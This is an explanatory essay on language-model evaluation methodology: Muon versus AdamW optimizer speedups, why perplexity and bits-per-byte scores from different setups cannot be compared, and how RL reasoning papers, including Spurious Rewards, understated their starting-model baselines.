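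The training lengths differ too. Qiu and colleagues used 20 tokens per parameter throughout, while the 1.1 figure comes from runs eight times as long. At the shorter length, the losses Wen and colleagues report for their largest model correspond to a speedup of just under 1.2, so training length explains part of the disagreement.

### Later evidence on Muon

Some of the original team have since moved closer to the view that weight decay is the problem. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), ordinary Muon again gained only about 10% at 1.2 billion parameters. Replacing weight decay with a rule that keeps each weight matrix at a fixed size raised the gain to 20–30%, and the gain grew with longer training. In a modern network, the size of a matrix has little effect on the output, but a step of a given length turns a large matrix less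 than a small one. Weight decay therefore affects how fast a matrix turns indirectly, by controlling its size, while the new rule sets that speed directly.

However, the 20% to 30% gain was measured with the new rule applied to Muon but not to AdamW, which can also benefit from it. On a public benchmark that counts the steps needed to reach a target loss, the rule reduced AdamW's count from 5,625 to 4,875 and left Muon's at 3,325. AdamW therefore needs about 1.7 times as many steps as Muon on that benchmark if only Muon gets the rule, but about 1.5 times as many if both do.

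In *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis*, Everett and Qiu (2026) studied longer training, with their smallest model trained on up to 256 times the compute-optimal amount of text. They tuned the learning rate separately for every optimizer, model size and training length. Muon was 1.4 to 1.7 times as fast as AdamW, and SOAP was 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast, with little change over most of the range of training lengths. This is good evidence that long training alone doesn't remove the gain. It provides little evidence about the effect of model size, because their largest model had only 253 million parameters.

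Khona and colleagues at NVIDIA ran the largest experiments, training models with up to 72 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active per token. Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW and worked better with very large batches. But they don't report a speedup ratio, and they transferred learning rates between optimizers by matching the typical step size instead of tuning each optimizer's separately. Qiu and colleagues consider that method incorrect for Muon. In the 72-billion-parameter comparison, Muon also used a gradually increasing batch size that ended at twice AdamW's, so the optimizer wasn't the only difference. Muon scored higher on coding and AdamW on mathematics.

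Developers have begun to switch from AdamW to Muon anyway. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models pretrained with Muon. Their choice suggests that Muon works at large scale, but it doesn't show whether Muon is 1.1 or 1.4 times as fast as AdamW.

### A different ranking

Another large comparison found different optimizers to be best. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained about 2,900 models with up to 720 million parameters. At the largest size, the best optimizers were MARS and AdEMAMix, which adds a second, slower running average of the gradient to AdamW. The basic version of Muon did worse than AdamW with small batches, though a version with weight decay on all parameters did much better. Several optimizers' leads over AdamW also shrank as training got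 longer.

Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement mostly to batch size. Semenov and colleagues did their most thorough tuning with batches of about 20,000 and 100,000 tokens, whereas Wen and colleagues used batches of at least 400,000. They argue that the noisy gradients from small batches favour MARS and AdEMAMix, which average out the noise.

That explanation is plausible for Muon but doesn't fit MARS. Semenov and colleagues found that MARS did poorly with their smallest batches and improved greatly with larger ones. Its lead at 720 million parameters came with batches of 1 million tokens. Wen and colleagues point instead to how those experiments were tuned. The learning rates were lower than the best ones Wen's group found in its own searches, and some had been carried over from smaller models. Wen's group didn't test AdEMAMix, so its place in the ranking remains open.

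### What would settle the dispute

All these researchers agree that settings tuned for one optimizer can't simply be reused for another and that rankings can change with training length. The studies that measured a speedup for Muon put it below 2x, and all found a clear gain on small models. The researchers disagree about whether that gain persists in larger models.

| Study | Parameters (billions) | Training text, as a multiple of compute-optimal | Muon's speedup |
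|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 0.1 to 1.2 | 1 to 8 | 1.2 to 1.4, falling to 1.1 |
| Qiu and colleagues | 0.19 to 1.4 | 1 | About 1.4 |
| Everett and Qiu | 0.05 to 0.25 | 1 to 256 | 1.4 to 1.7 |

The most direct test would be to train a 7-billion-parameter model on the compute-optimal amount of text, where Muon would be slightly behind AdamW according to Wen and colleagues' curves but well ahead if its speedup were constant. Both optimizers would need the same architecture, data and batch size, equally thorough searches over learning rate and weight decay, and a learning rate that decays fully by the end of training.

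A test that needs less compute would repeat the longest run at 1.2 billion parameters and tune Muon's weight decay as carefully as AdamW's. Given the AdamW losses Wen and colleagues report, Muon would need to reach a loss of about 2.739 instead of 2.748 to show a speedup of 1.4. Because the difference is only 0.009, each optimizer would need several runs with different random seeds.

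## When two perplexities cannot be compared

Researchers can debate a loss difference of 0.009 between two optimizers because every run in such a study uses the same test text, tokenizer and scoring program. Perplexities from different papers often share none of these, and any one mismatch can change the score by more than a typical new idea does. A reader can correct some mismatches with a little arithmetic, but others require running the models again.

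### Test text and preprocessing

Two standard tests for models that predict one character at a time, text8 and the Hutter Prize data, consist of Wikipedia text. The Hutter Prize data include markup code and non-Latin scripts, while text8 has only lower-case letters and spaces. Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models*, trained networks of the same design on each. They got 1.24 bits per character on the Hutter Prize data and 1.27 on text8, so the text with fewer symbols was slightly harder to predict, probably because markup is repetitive. When they let the networks keep learning during the test, a technique described below, the scores fell to 1.08 and 1.19. A reader who mistook these for scores on the same text would think they came from two different methods, one 0.11 bits better than the other.

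### Vocabulary and unknown words

A model that predicts whole words has a fixed vocabulary, and a test text usually contains words outside it. A common solution is to replace all of them with a single word, "unknown". The model then only has to predict that some rare word comes next, not which one. If the vocabulary were empty, every word in the text would become "unknown", and the model would predict it with a probability of 1 each time and get a perplexity of 1, the best possible score.

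Goodman left unknown words out of his perplexity calculations. He used the same vocabulary of 58,546 words in all his experiments, so his scores can be compared with each other, but not with those of a paper that used another vocabulary or counted unknown words. He also counted the symbols that mark the ends of sentences, paragraphs and articles, which can lower perplexity because a sentence end is easy to predict after a full stop.

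In an invented example, a text of 1,000 words contains 20 rare names, and a model has a perplexity of 100 on the other 980 words. The model gives each name a probability of 1 in 100,000 if the name is in its vocabulary, and gives "unknown" a probability of 2% if it isn't.

| Treatment of the 20 names | Words counted | Total bits | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted like other words | 1,000 | 6,843 | 115 |
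| Left out | 980 | 6,511 | 100 |
| Replaced with "unknown" | 1,000 | 6,624 | 99 |

The treatment of 2% of the words changes perplexity by about 14%, as much as the best smoothing method gains over a mediocre one.

Models tested on the same articles may still have different vocabularies. Grave, Joulin and Usunier (2016), in *Improving Neural Language Models with a Continuous Cache*, trained one LSTM on WikiText-2 and another on WikiText-103, which has about 50 times as much training text and the same test articles. The perplexities were 99.3 and 48.7, and they described the results as comparable. But the vocabularies have 33,000 and 267,000 words, so WikiText-2 replaces more of the rare words with "unknown". This makes its test easier, so the benefit of the extra training text is probably larger than the difference between the two perplexities.

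In languages written without spaces between words, such as Chinese, the vocabulary can also determine how many words a text has. A researcher asked about such a case in *How to compare LMs training with different vocabularies?*, a post on the SRILM User List. Two models with different vocabularies had perplexities of 416 and 190 on the same test set, although their total log-probabilities differed by only 1.4%. Judging by these figures, the scoring program divided by about 32,100 words for the first model and 36,400 for the second. Dividing both totals by 32,100 gives perplexities of 416 and 384, which reduces the gap from 54% to 8%, assuming that neither model skipped any unknown words. The model with the lower perplexity made more errors in speech recognition. The person who replied called such comparisons "hard or impossible".

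### Tokenizers and bits per byte

Large language models mostly avoid unknown words by splitting rare words into smaller tokens. However, two models with different tokenizers split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, but there are fewer of them, so perplexity per token can't show which of the two models predicts the text better.

Measuring bits per byte fixes this by dividing by a length that doesn't depend on the tokenizer. An ordinary English letter takes up one byte. If a model cuts a text of B bytes into T tokens and has a perplexity of PP per token, it needs log₂ PP bits for the average token and T times as many for the whole text. Therefore

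$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{T \times \log_2 PP}{B}$$

Suppose two models read the same text of 1,000 bytes:

| | Tokens | Perplexity per token | Bits per token | Total bits | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 250 | 12 | 3.585 | 896 | 0.896 |
| Model B | 200 | 20 | 4.322 | 864 | 0.864 |

Model B is better although its perplexity is higher. To match it, model A would need a perplexity of 11.0 on its own tokens.

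*Byte Language Models* (2026) uses this formula to compare models that read single bytes with models that read tokens. Readers who prefer perplexity can calculate it per word, as *Multiscale Byte Language Models* (2025) does, by dividing the total bits by the number of words and raising 2 to the result. If the text above has 180 words, model A has a perplexity of 31.5 per word and model B has 27.9. *Perplexity gap analysis*, from the documentation of the open language-model project Marin, describes a tool that assigns each token's loss to the bytes it covers, so that researchers can also compare two models on a chosen part of a text.

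Bits per byte works less well for comparisons across languages, because a Russian letter takes two bytes and a Hindi character takes three. A model can therefore get fewer bits per byte in Russian than in English without predicting Russian any better. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses bits per byte within each language, but when comparing languages it also uses bits per sentence, measured on translations of the same sentences.

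### Is bits per byte neutral between tokenizers?

Recent papers disagree about this. *Objective vs. Search* (2026) calls bits per byte directly comparable across tokenizers, because the number of bytes is a property of the raw text. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, object that it favours some tokenizers even when the models have learned nothing. An untrained model gives roughly the same probability to each of the V tokens in its vocabulary, so it needs log₂ V bits per token and

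$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{T}{B}\log_2 V$$

A larger vocabulary raises the number of bits per token but lowers the number of tokens per byte, and the two effects don't cancel out. In Parameter Golf, a contest that OpenAI ran in spring 2026, participants trained small language models under tight limits on size and training time, and the lowest bits per byte won. *Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026), a study of the contest, gives an average of about 2.4 bytes per token for a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens and 3.7 for one of 8,192. An untrained model would therefore score 10/2.4, or 4.2 bits per byte, with the small vocabulary and 13/3.7, or 3.5, with the large one.

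A tokenizer can give a model a head start before any training. The usual method of building one, byte-pair encoding, turns frequent strings into single tokens, so even a model that picks tokens at random produces common strings more often than rare ones. Schaeffer and Koyejo found that untrained models scored best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens on English web text, 504 on Hindi and 117,000 on Russian.

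They also prove that no score can avoid the problem without giving up something else. Ideally, only the true probabilities would get the best score, two systems that give every text the same probability would score the same, and all untrained systems would tie. But two untrained systems with different tokenizers can make different predictions. If the text really follows system 1's predictions, a model that uses system 1's tokenizer but copies system 2's predictions must score worse than system 1. The copy must score the same as system 2, because their predictions are identical, so system 2 scores worse than system 1 and the untrained systems don't tie.

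Bits per byte measures how well a tokenizer and a model together predict a text, but it doesn't separate their contributions. Training seems to remove most of the advantage one tokenizer has over another before training. When leading entries in Parameter Golf moved from vocabularies of 1,024 tokens to 8,192, the gap between the untrained models was about 0.65 bits per byte, but the best verified score improved by only 0.17 from all causes. A comparison meant to show that a new architecture is better should still use the same tokenizer for both models, since gains in language modelling are often smaller than the advantage that remains after training.

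Fewer bits per byte may not mean better results on tasks either. Schaeffer and Koyejo analysed models that other researchers had trained with 85 tokenizers on the same documents. If bits per byte predicted task scores perfectly, the correlation would be −1. It was −0.30 on the GSM8K mathematics problems, −0.28 and −0.22 on two programming tests, and +0.02 on a grammar test. Noise in the task scores weakens any correlation, but the grammar test, which had the correlation closest to zero, was the least noisy of the four.

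Two models can differ in bits per byte without a matching difference in accuracy, partly because bits per byte depends on the probability a model gives to the exact wording of an answer. On a multiple-choice question, that probability is the product of the probability of giving any of the listed options and the probability of choosing the right one among them. Only the second affects accuracy, and in 49 trained models, changing the tokenizer mostly changed the first.

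Another proposed measure compares each model with a word-frequency model that uses the same tokenizer. Tao and colleagues used it to choose vocabulary sizes, and supported it by reporting a correlation of 0.989 with bits per character. Schaeffer and Koyejo show that this correlation came from pooling small and large models, since large models score better on both measures. After they removed the effect of model size, the correlation was 0.057. The largest vocabulary tested, 96,256 tokens, scored best on bits per character at every model size, while vocabularies between 10,240 and 48,128 tokens scored best on the other measure. The choice of measure can therefore change which vocabulary size a paper recommends, even when the training runs are the same.

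### What the conversion doesn't repair

A model can usually produce the same string in several ways, for example "party" as one token or as "par" followed by "ty". The true probability of a text is the sum over all the ways of cutting it up:

$$P(\text{text}) = \sum_{t} P(t)$$

where t runs over the token sequences that spell the text. Standard scoring uses only the sequence that the tokenizer produces, so it makes the model look slightly worse than it is. *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations* (2021) argues for the full sum, which it estimates by sampling. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) proves that computing the sum exactly is #P-hard, which means that a fast method almost certainly doesn't exist.

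The error is usually small. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, estimated it at no more than 0.5% of the log-likelihood in most cases, though more for text with long, complex words. For model B above, 0.5% is about 4 bits, while the gap between the two models is 32 bits. The error matters more when a token-based model narrowly loses to a byte-level model, which has only one way to encode a text and so doesn't have this error.

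Differences in how programs clean up the text can distort the comparison more. If a program converts the test text to lower case, its model never has to predict a capital letter, but dividing the total loss by the original number of bytes scores the model as if it had predicted the whole text. The fair solution is to keep enough information to reconstruct the original. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* highlights an entry that did this by turning capitalisation into separate tokens and counting the bytes of the original text.

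### How much context each prediction gets

A language model can read only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window. The quickest way to score a longer text is to cut it into separate blocks of that length. The first tokens of each block are then hard to predict because almost nothing comes before them, a problem researchers call the "early token curse". A sliding window avoids most of this problem by moving forward by a shorter distance, called the stride, and scoring only the new tokens at each step, with the earlier ones as context.

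Hugging Face's guide *Perplexity of fixed-length models* scores GPT-2 Large on WikiText-2 in two ways. Splitting the text into separate blocks of 1,024 tokens gives a perplexity of 19.44. Using a sliding window with a stride of 512, so that every token after the first window has at least 512 tokens before it, gives 16.44. That is a reduction of 15%, or 0.24 bits per token, with no change to the model. An author who used the sliding window for a new model and took the baseline's block score from another paper could report a 15% improvement even if the new model were no better.

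In Parameter Golf, the official baseline scored text in separate blocks of 1,024 tokens. According to Paudel and Sheshappanavar, switching to a stride of 64 lowered its score by 0.032 bits per byte, about a fifth of the total improvement over the contest. Scoring the text also took 16 times as much computation.

Comparing the perplexities of two models with different context windows is unfair even if both are scored in blocks. In blocks of 512 tokens, about 20% of the tokens have fewer than 100 tokens before them in the block, compared with only 5% in blocks of 2,048. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) notes that this favours models with longer windows and that a sliding window reduces the advantage.

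The same effect can make a model appear to use distant words when it doesn't. *Train Short, Test Long* (2021) introduced ALiBi, a method that lets a model read longer inputs than it saw in training. Perplexity fell as the inputs got longer, but the paper attributes this largely to the smaller share of tokens near the start of a block.

When a model generates text, it produces one token at a time with as much context as the window allows. As *Shortformer* (2020) points out, this is equivalent to a stride of 1, so a sliding window is closer to how people use the model. Older recurrent networks such as the LSTM carry a memory from one block to the next, but the scoring program can still affect their perplexity. Melis and colleagues found that perplexity on their word-level data sets was 0.3 worse when the program processed the test text as 64 parallel parts instead of reading it straight through,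 probably because each part starts with an empty memory.

### Models that adapt to the test text

Words tend to repeat within a text. Grave and colleagues give the example of "tiger", which makes up 2.8% of the words in Wikipedia's article on tigers but 0.0037% of Wikipedia as a whole. Their neural cache uses this to improve an already trained network. At each position i in the text, it stores the network's internal state h, a list of numbers that represents the preceding words, together with the word x that came next. When the current state resembles a stored one, the cache raises the probability of the word that followed it:

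$$P_{\text{cache}}(w) \propto \sum_{i:\,x_{i+1}=w} \exp(\theta\, h_t \cdot h_i)$$

$$P(w) = (1-\lambda)\,P_{\text{network}}(w) + \lambda\,P_{\text{cache}}(w)$$

Here t is the current position and λ is the weight of the cache. If θ is 0, the cache counts recent words, like the simplest caches used with n-gram models. A larger θ gives more weight to similar contexts.

Dynamic evaluation changes the network itself during the test. Krause and colleagues' program scores five words, adjusts the parameters to make those five words more likely, and moves on to the next five. In its simpler form, the update is

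$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L + \lambda\,(\theta_{\text{trained}} - \theta)$$

where θ now stands for the network's parameters, ∇L is the gradient of the loss on the words just scored and η is the learning rate. The last term pulls the parameters back towards their trained values, so the effect of old text fades. The score is a valid probability because the model never learns from a word before predicting it.

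The perplexities below are for WikiText-2, where both methods work especially well because the articles are in their original order.

| Model | No adaptation | Neural cache | Dynamic evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, Grave and colleagues | 99.3 | 68.9 | not tested |
| LSTM, Krause and colleagues | 103.4 | not tested | 59.8 |
| AWD-LSTM, original | 65.8 | 52.0 | not tested |
| AWD-LSTM, Krause and colleagues' copy | 66.1 | not tested | 44.3 |

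The AWD-LSTM is a better network than Krause and colleagues' basic LSTM. Its perplexity is 36% lower when neither model adapts and 26% lower when both do. But when only the basic LSTM adapts, its perplexity is 10% lower than the AWD-LSTM's. An adapted model should therefore be compared with an adapted baseline.

If a paper leaves out the adapted baseline, readers can't estimate it by subtracting a standard percentage, because the gain from adaptation varies too much between models and datasets. Dynamic evaluation lowered perplexity on WikiText-2 by 42% for the basic LSTM and 33% for the AWD-LSTM, but on the Penn Treebank by only 16% and 11%. *Dynamic Evaluation of Transformer Language Models* (2019) reports a gain of 9% on WikiText-103 for Transformer-XL, a stronger model with a longer memory.

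Adaptation can make a model worse. Grave and colleagues tested their cache on LAMBADA, where the task is to predict the last word of a short passage from a novel. In the main test passages, that word had usually appeared earlier in the passage, and the cache lowered perplexity from 4,088 to 138. In ordinary control passages, the last word had rarely appeared earlier, and the cache raised perplexity from 94 to 129.

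Authors can avoid the problem by leaving adaptation out, as Melis and colleagues did to compare network designs, or by reporting scores with and without it for every model. *genCNN* (2015) reports both for a new network and an LSTM on the Penn Treebank. The new network's perplexity is 8% lower than the LSTM's without adaptation (116.4 against 126) and 9% lower with it (106.3 against 117). Comparing the adapted new network with the unadapted LSTM would have made the gap 16%.

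### Test-time training

Dynamic evaluation has returned under the name "test-time training". *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) introduces the idea with a model whose only input is the previous token. Updating the model's parameters after every prediction gives it a memory of earlier text. Such a model needs a baseline with access to the same earlier text, through either its own updates or a long enough context window.

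In Parameter Golf, OpenAI accepted test-time training if the model adapted only to text that the program had already scored, but said that such entries made it harder to tell a better model from a better evaluation strategy. Some participants went further. In *Return to the Competition*, Maio describes a method that fitted 1,536 numbers to 96 tokens at a time and reached 0.66 bits per byte, while the best verified entry in the contest scored 1.058. Maio judged this version too aggressive to submit, writing that "at some point, eval-time optimization becomes test-set memorization".

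If the program fits the numbers to the same tokens it then scores, the result no longer measures prediction. Reconstructing the text from the model would also require the 1,536 fitted numbers. Even at one bit each, these would take 1,536 bits, while 96 tokens at 0.66 bits per byte take fewer than 250. Paudel and Sheshappanavar excluded 48 entries with scores below 0.9 from their analysis because they suspected that information from the test text had leaked into the models.

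## Starting models scored too low

When researchers train a language model further, they usually report its accuracy on a set of questions before and after. The starting model is the baseline, and its score depends on how researchers test it. An unsuitable prompt alone can lower that score by more than ten percentage points. The reported gain then includes points that the starting model would have scored with a better prompt and no further training.

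### How training can teach only the answer format

Most known examples come from reinforcement learning (RL) on mathematics problems. The usual prompt is to reason step by step and put the final answer inside markup called a box. A program called a parser then compares the contents of the box with the correct answer. If the model solves the problem but omits the box, or reaches the output limit before writing it, the parser finds nothing and the problem counts as wrong.

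Let f be the share of responses with a readable answer and c the share of those answers that are correct. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = f \times c$$

Suppose the starting model has f = 0.75 and c = 0.64, so its accuracy is 48%. If training raises f to 1 and leaves c unchanged, accuracy rises to 64%. A paper could report this as a 16-point gain in reasoning, although the model reasons no better. RL is well suited to raising f, because an answer usually earns a reward only if the training program can read it.

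A poorly chosen sampling temperature can also lower the starting model's score. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token, and at 0 the model always picks the most probable one. The best temperature differs between models, so one that works well for the trained model may not work well for the starting model.

In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on RL for reasoning. Several of these reported large gains from weak training signals, such as a single example, the model's own confidence or random rewards. Chandak and colleagues compared each paper's score for its starting model with figures from the model's developer or a standardised evaluation. Most of the papers had scored the starting model much too low, and in quite a few cases the trained model scored lower than the starting model does when tested properly. The likely causes included unsuitable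 prompts and temperatures, poor parsers and different output limits.

Chandak and colleagues used published numbers instead of rerunning the models. Some of the developer's figures came from prompts with worked examples, which can make the comparison unfair to an RL paper that used none. Chandak and colleagues concede this, but argue that training meant to improve reasoning should at least beat a prompt that requires no training.

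### The 21-point gain from random rewards

One of the seven papers, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. In one experiment, a virtual coin toss decided whether each response earned a reward. Accuracy still rose from 49.4% to 70.8%, a gain of 21.4 points. Rewarding correct answers gave a gain of 29.1 points.

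However, *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) measured the same untrained model at 64.3%. Prabhu co-wrote both that study and the critique, but two other RL papers, Absolute Zero and SimpleRL-Zoo, give similar figures of 64.8% and 63.6%. The last column below corrects only the starting score and keeps the final scores that Shao and colleagues reported.

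| What earned a reward | Final accuracy | Published gain (from 49.4) | Gain from 64.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 78.5 | +29.1 | +14.2 |
| The model's own most common answer | 76.5 | +27.1 | +12.2 |
| The correct answer, with one training example | 75.4 | +26.0 | +11.1 |
| An incorrect answer | 73.5 | +24.1 | +9.2 |
| A coin toss | 70.8 | +21.4 | +6.5 |
| Any answer in a box | 63.2 | +13.8 | −1.1 |

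After the correction, about 70% of the gain from random rewards disappears, and the model rewarded for using the box scores slightly lower than the untrained one. Correct rewards keep about half of their gain. Random rewards now achieve 46% of the gain from correct rewards instead of 74%, which weakens the claim that the two nearly match.

Shao and colleagues had not picked an obscure test. They used Qwen's official prompt and the default evaluation of a popular RL program. They also reported how much the untrained model's score depends on the prompt:

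| Prompt | Accuracy of the untrained model | Responses with a readable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4% | 78.9% |
| A label reading "Math Problem" | 55.8% | 72.1% |
| The prompt from *A Sober Look* | 61.6% | 93.1% |
| The prompt from SimpleRL-Zoo | 63.2% | 85.4% |
| Meaningless Latin placeholder text | 68.8% | 84.1% |

The two published starting scores differ by 14.9 points, mostly because of the prompt. Switching to the *Sober Look* prompt closes 12.2 of those points. The placeholder text brings the untrained model's score within two points of the model trained on random rewards. Format explains only part of the prompt's effect, because the "Math Problem" label raised accuracy while lowering the share of readable answers.

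Another part is the model's tendency to reason in Python code that it cannot run. Before training, 65% of its responses contained Python. Those responses were correct 60.9% of the time, against 28.0% for the others. Training on random rewards raised the share with Python above 90%. But when Shao and colleagues made every response begin with a statement that the solution would use Python, the untrained model's accuracy rose to 64.4%. This is a much stronger baseline, measured in the same paper with the same testing program, and training on random rewards beat it by only 6.4 points.

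### Why random rewards have any effect

The RL algorithm in these experiments, GRPO, compares the rewards for several responses to the same question. If the rewards are random, they should push the model in no particular direction on average. Shao and colleagues trace the improvement to a limit, called clipping, that discourages large changes in a token's probability π between rounds of training:

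$$0.8 \le \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}} \le 1.2$$

The upper limit for a token with a probability of 0.85 is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the limit never restricts that token. For a token with a probability of 0.02, the limit is 0.024. Clipping therefore restricts unlikely tokens more than likely ones and strengthens the model's existing tendencies. One of this model's tendencies is to write Python, which happens to work well. Without clipping, random rewards brought no meaningful improvement on average, although individual runs varied widely.

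In a simple problem that didn't involve language models, Oertell, Zhan and colleagues also found that GRPO favours choices the starting model already prefers. In their reasoning experiments, random rewards could raise accuracy or lower it considerably.

In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues write that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". They and their critics therefore largely agree that training brought out abilities the model already had. The critics argue that much of the reported gain was available without training, which makes 21.4 points a poor measure of what RL added.

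### Would a better test raise both scores?

In an online discussion of the critique, a reader objected that a better test setup might add 15 points to every score. If so, the model trained on random rewards would reach about 86%, and its gain would still be about 21 points. The objection is sound in principle, because subtracting the starting model's 64.3 from the trained model's 70.8 mixes scores from two setups. A proper test would run both models in the same good setup.

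Chandak and colleagues agreed that this would be ideal, but replied that, as far as they knew, the papers' trained models weren't public. Their main point was that if changing the test settings can raise accuracy, a higher score after RL doesn't show that reasoning improved. The reader concluded that the RL papers offered too little evidence for their claims. That seems fair based on published scores alone, though it doesn't show that the claims were wrong.

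Shao and colleagues' preprint gives strong evidence against the objection that a better prompt raises the starting and final scores equally. They repeated the training with different prompts, using the same prompt in training and testing. With Qwen's default, the "Math Problem" label and the SimpleRL-Zoo prompt, the models started at 49.4%, 55.8% and 63.2% respectively but reached similar final accuracy. A better prompt thus raised the starting score much more than the final one. If all three runs with random rewards ended near 70.8%, the gains would be about 21, 15 and 8 points. Changes to temperature or output limits could affect the scores differently.

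*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by the Spurious Rewards team that accompanied the preprint, comes closest to a reply. It acknowledges that papers report different baseline numbers because models are sensitive to prompts, but maintains that the results are robust across several prompts. The claim of robustness is reasonable for the final accuracy but not for the size of the gain. The post also links to models, which should help others run the missing comparison.

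The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* keeps the 21.4-point figure but recommends that researchers include random or incorrect rewards as a control when they test a new RL method. This control helps even if the starting score is too low, because the same error inflates the gains from both the new method and the control. If the new method gains no more than random rewards do, the experiment doesn't show that the method's own reward matters.

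### Tests in which one question is worth three points

Even a well-chosen setup can give a misleading starting score if the test is small. Two popular mathematics tests, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, have only 30 and 40 questions, so each question is worth 3.3 or 2.5 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models on these tests and on MATH-500 with 20 random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. AIME scores varied by up to 15 points between seeds.

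Variation of this kind is easy to estimate. If a model solves question i with probability pᵢ on a single attempt, the standard deviation of its score over repeated runs of N questions is

$$\text{SD} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i)}$$

Suppose a model has an even chance of solving each of 10 of the 30 AIME questions, and always solves or always fails the rest. The standard deviation of its score on a single run is then 5.3 points. The difference between single runs of two identical models has a standard deviation of 7.5 points, so a paper could easily report a gain of that size from training that did nothing. Averaging ten runs of each model reduces the standard deviation of the difference to 2.4 points, but it doesn't make the 30 questions more representative of mathematics in general.

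Other settings had effects of a similar size. Changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points, and running the same model on different computers moved them by up to 8. Low output limits lowered scores by cutting off long solutions. The RL and other reasoning papers that Hochlehnert and colleagues list used output limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens and averaged from 1 to 64 runs, so readers can't safely compare scores across them.

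Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models with the same testing program, suitable prompts and the best sampling settings for each model. They averaged ten runs on the small tests and three on MATH-500. The table gives their results for models that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 64.3 | 20.7 | 8.7 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo (RL) | 76.9 | 22.7 | 10.7 |
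| LIMR (RL) | 76.5 | 30.7 | 7.8 |
| Oat-Zero (RL) | 79.4 | 28.0 | 8.8 |
| Qwen's own instruction-trained version | 82.9 | 15.7 | 10.7 |

On MATH-500, gains of 12 to 15 points remain when the starting model is tested properly. The critique of *Spurious Rewards* lacked this kind of matched comparison, though the gains here are for different trained models. They are close to the 14.2 points left for correct rewards after the correction above. On AIME, LIMR gained 10 points on the 2024 questions but nothing on the 2025 questions, which Hochlehnert and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting.

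RL improved a smaller model much less when that model had already been trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. The Open-RS paper had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. Among the RL versions of this model, only DeepScaleR improved robustly, from 28.7% to 37.0% on AIME 2024 and from 22.3% to 30.3% on AIME 2025. The abstract's conclusion that RL yields "only modest improvements" therefore fits this model better than it fits Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

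### When the surprising results hold

Random rewards mostly failed on models outside the Qwen family. In *Mirage or Method* (2025; ICLR 2026), Wu, Wang and colleagues tested random rewards, training on a single example, and training only on penalties for wrong answers. They hypothesized that these shortcuts work only if the model is already good at the task, which they measured by how often at least one of several attempts is correct.

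They trained Qwen2.5-7B (a general model) and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics and logic puzzles. The Qwen results below include SynLogic, a collection of puzzles that the model could hardly solve before training.

| Training | MATH-500 (start: 40.8) | SynLogic (start: 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rewards, all examples | 71.0 | 42.6 |
| Only penalties for wrong answers | 68.7 | 1.5 |
| One selected example | 65.2 | 0.8 |
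| Random rewards | 57.5 | 10.2 |

The shortcuts work on mathematics but do little or nothing on SynLogic, where correct rewards greatly improve performance. Llama, which was weaker at mathematics, lost 5.7 points on MATH-500 with random rewards.

A rival explanation is that Qwen had memorised the mathematics test. When Wu and colleagues showed it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest word for word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for Llama. It never did this on a set of puzzles called Operation, but random rewards still raised its accuracy on those puzzles from 27.2% to 53.6%. Memorisation may explain part of the effect on MATH-500, but random rewards can help without it.

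The study's own starting score of 40.8% on MATH-500 is also questionable, because Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the same starting model, Qwen2.5-7B, at 64.6%. From a start of 64.6%, training with correct rewards gains 6.4 points, training on the single example gains 0.6, and training with random rewards loses 7.1. The two setups differ, so the earlier objection applies to this correction too.

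A low starting score could produce the pattern Wu and colleagues describe. If a model can solve a problem but often fails to give a readable answer, it will do badly on one attempt and well over several. It will then count as good at the task by their measure, and any training that makes its answers more readable will look effective. The SynLogic results are harder to explain this way, because correct rewards did more than four times as well as random ones in the same setup.

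### When the baseline already contains reasoning

A baseline can also score too high for the question at hand if it already includes what is being tested. Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Researchers measure its benefit against a direct answer, which they can get in two ways. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, November 2026) compared the two.

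In the requested baseline, the evaluator prompts the model to give only the final answer, but the model can ignore this instruction. In the forced baseline, the evaluator starts the model's reply with the opening of the answer box and stops the model after at most 16 more tokens, which leaves no room for reasoning. Only 4 of 20 published comparisons constrained the direct answer.

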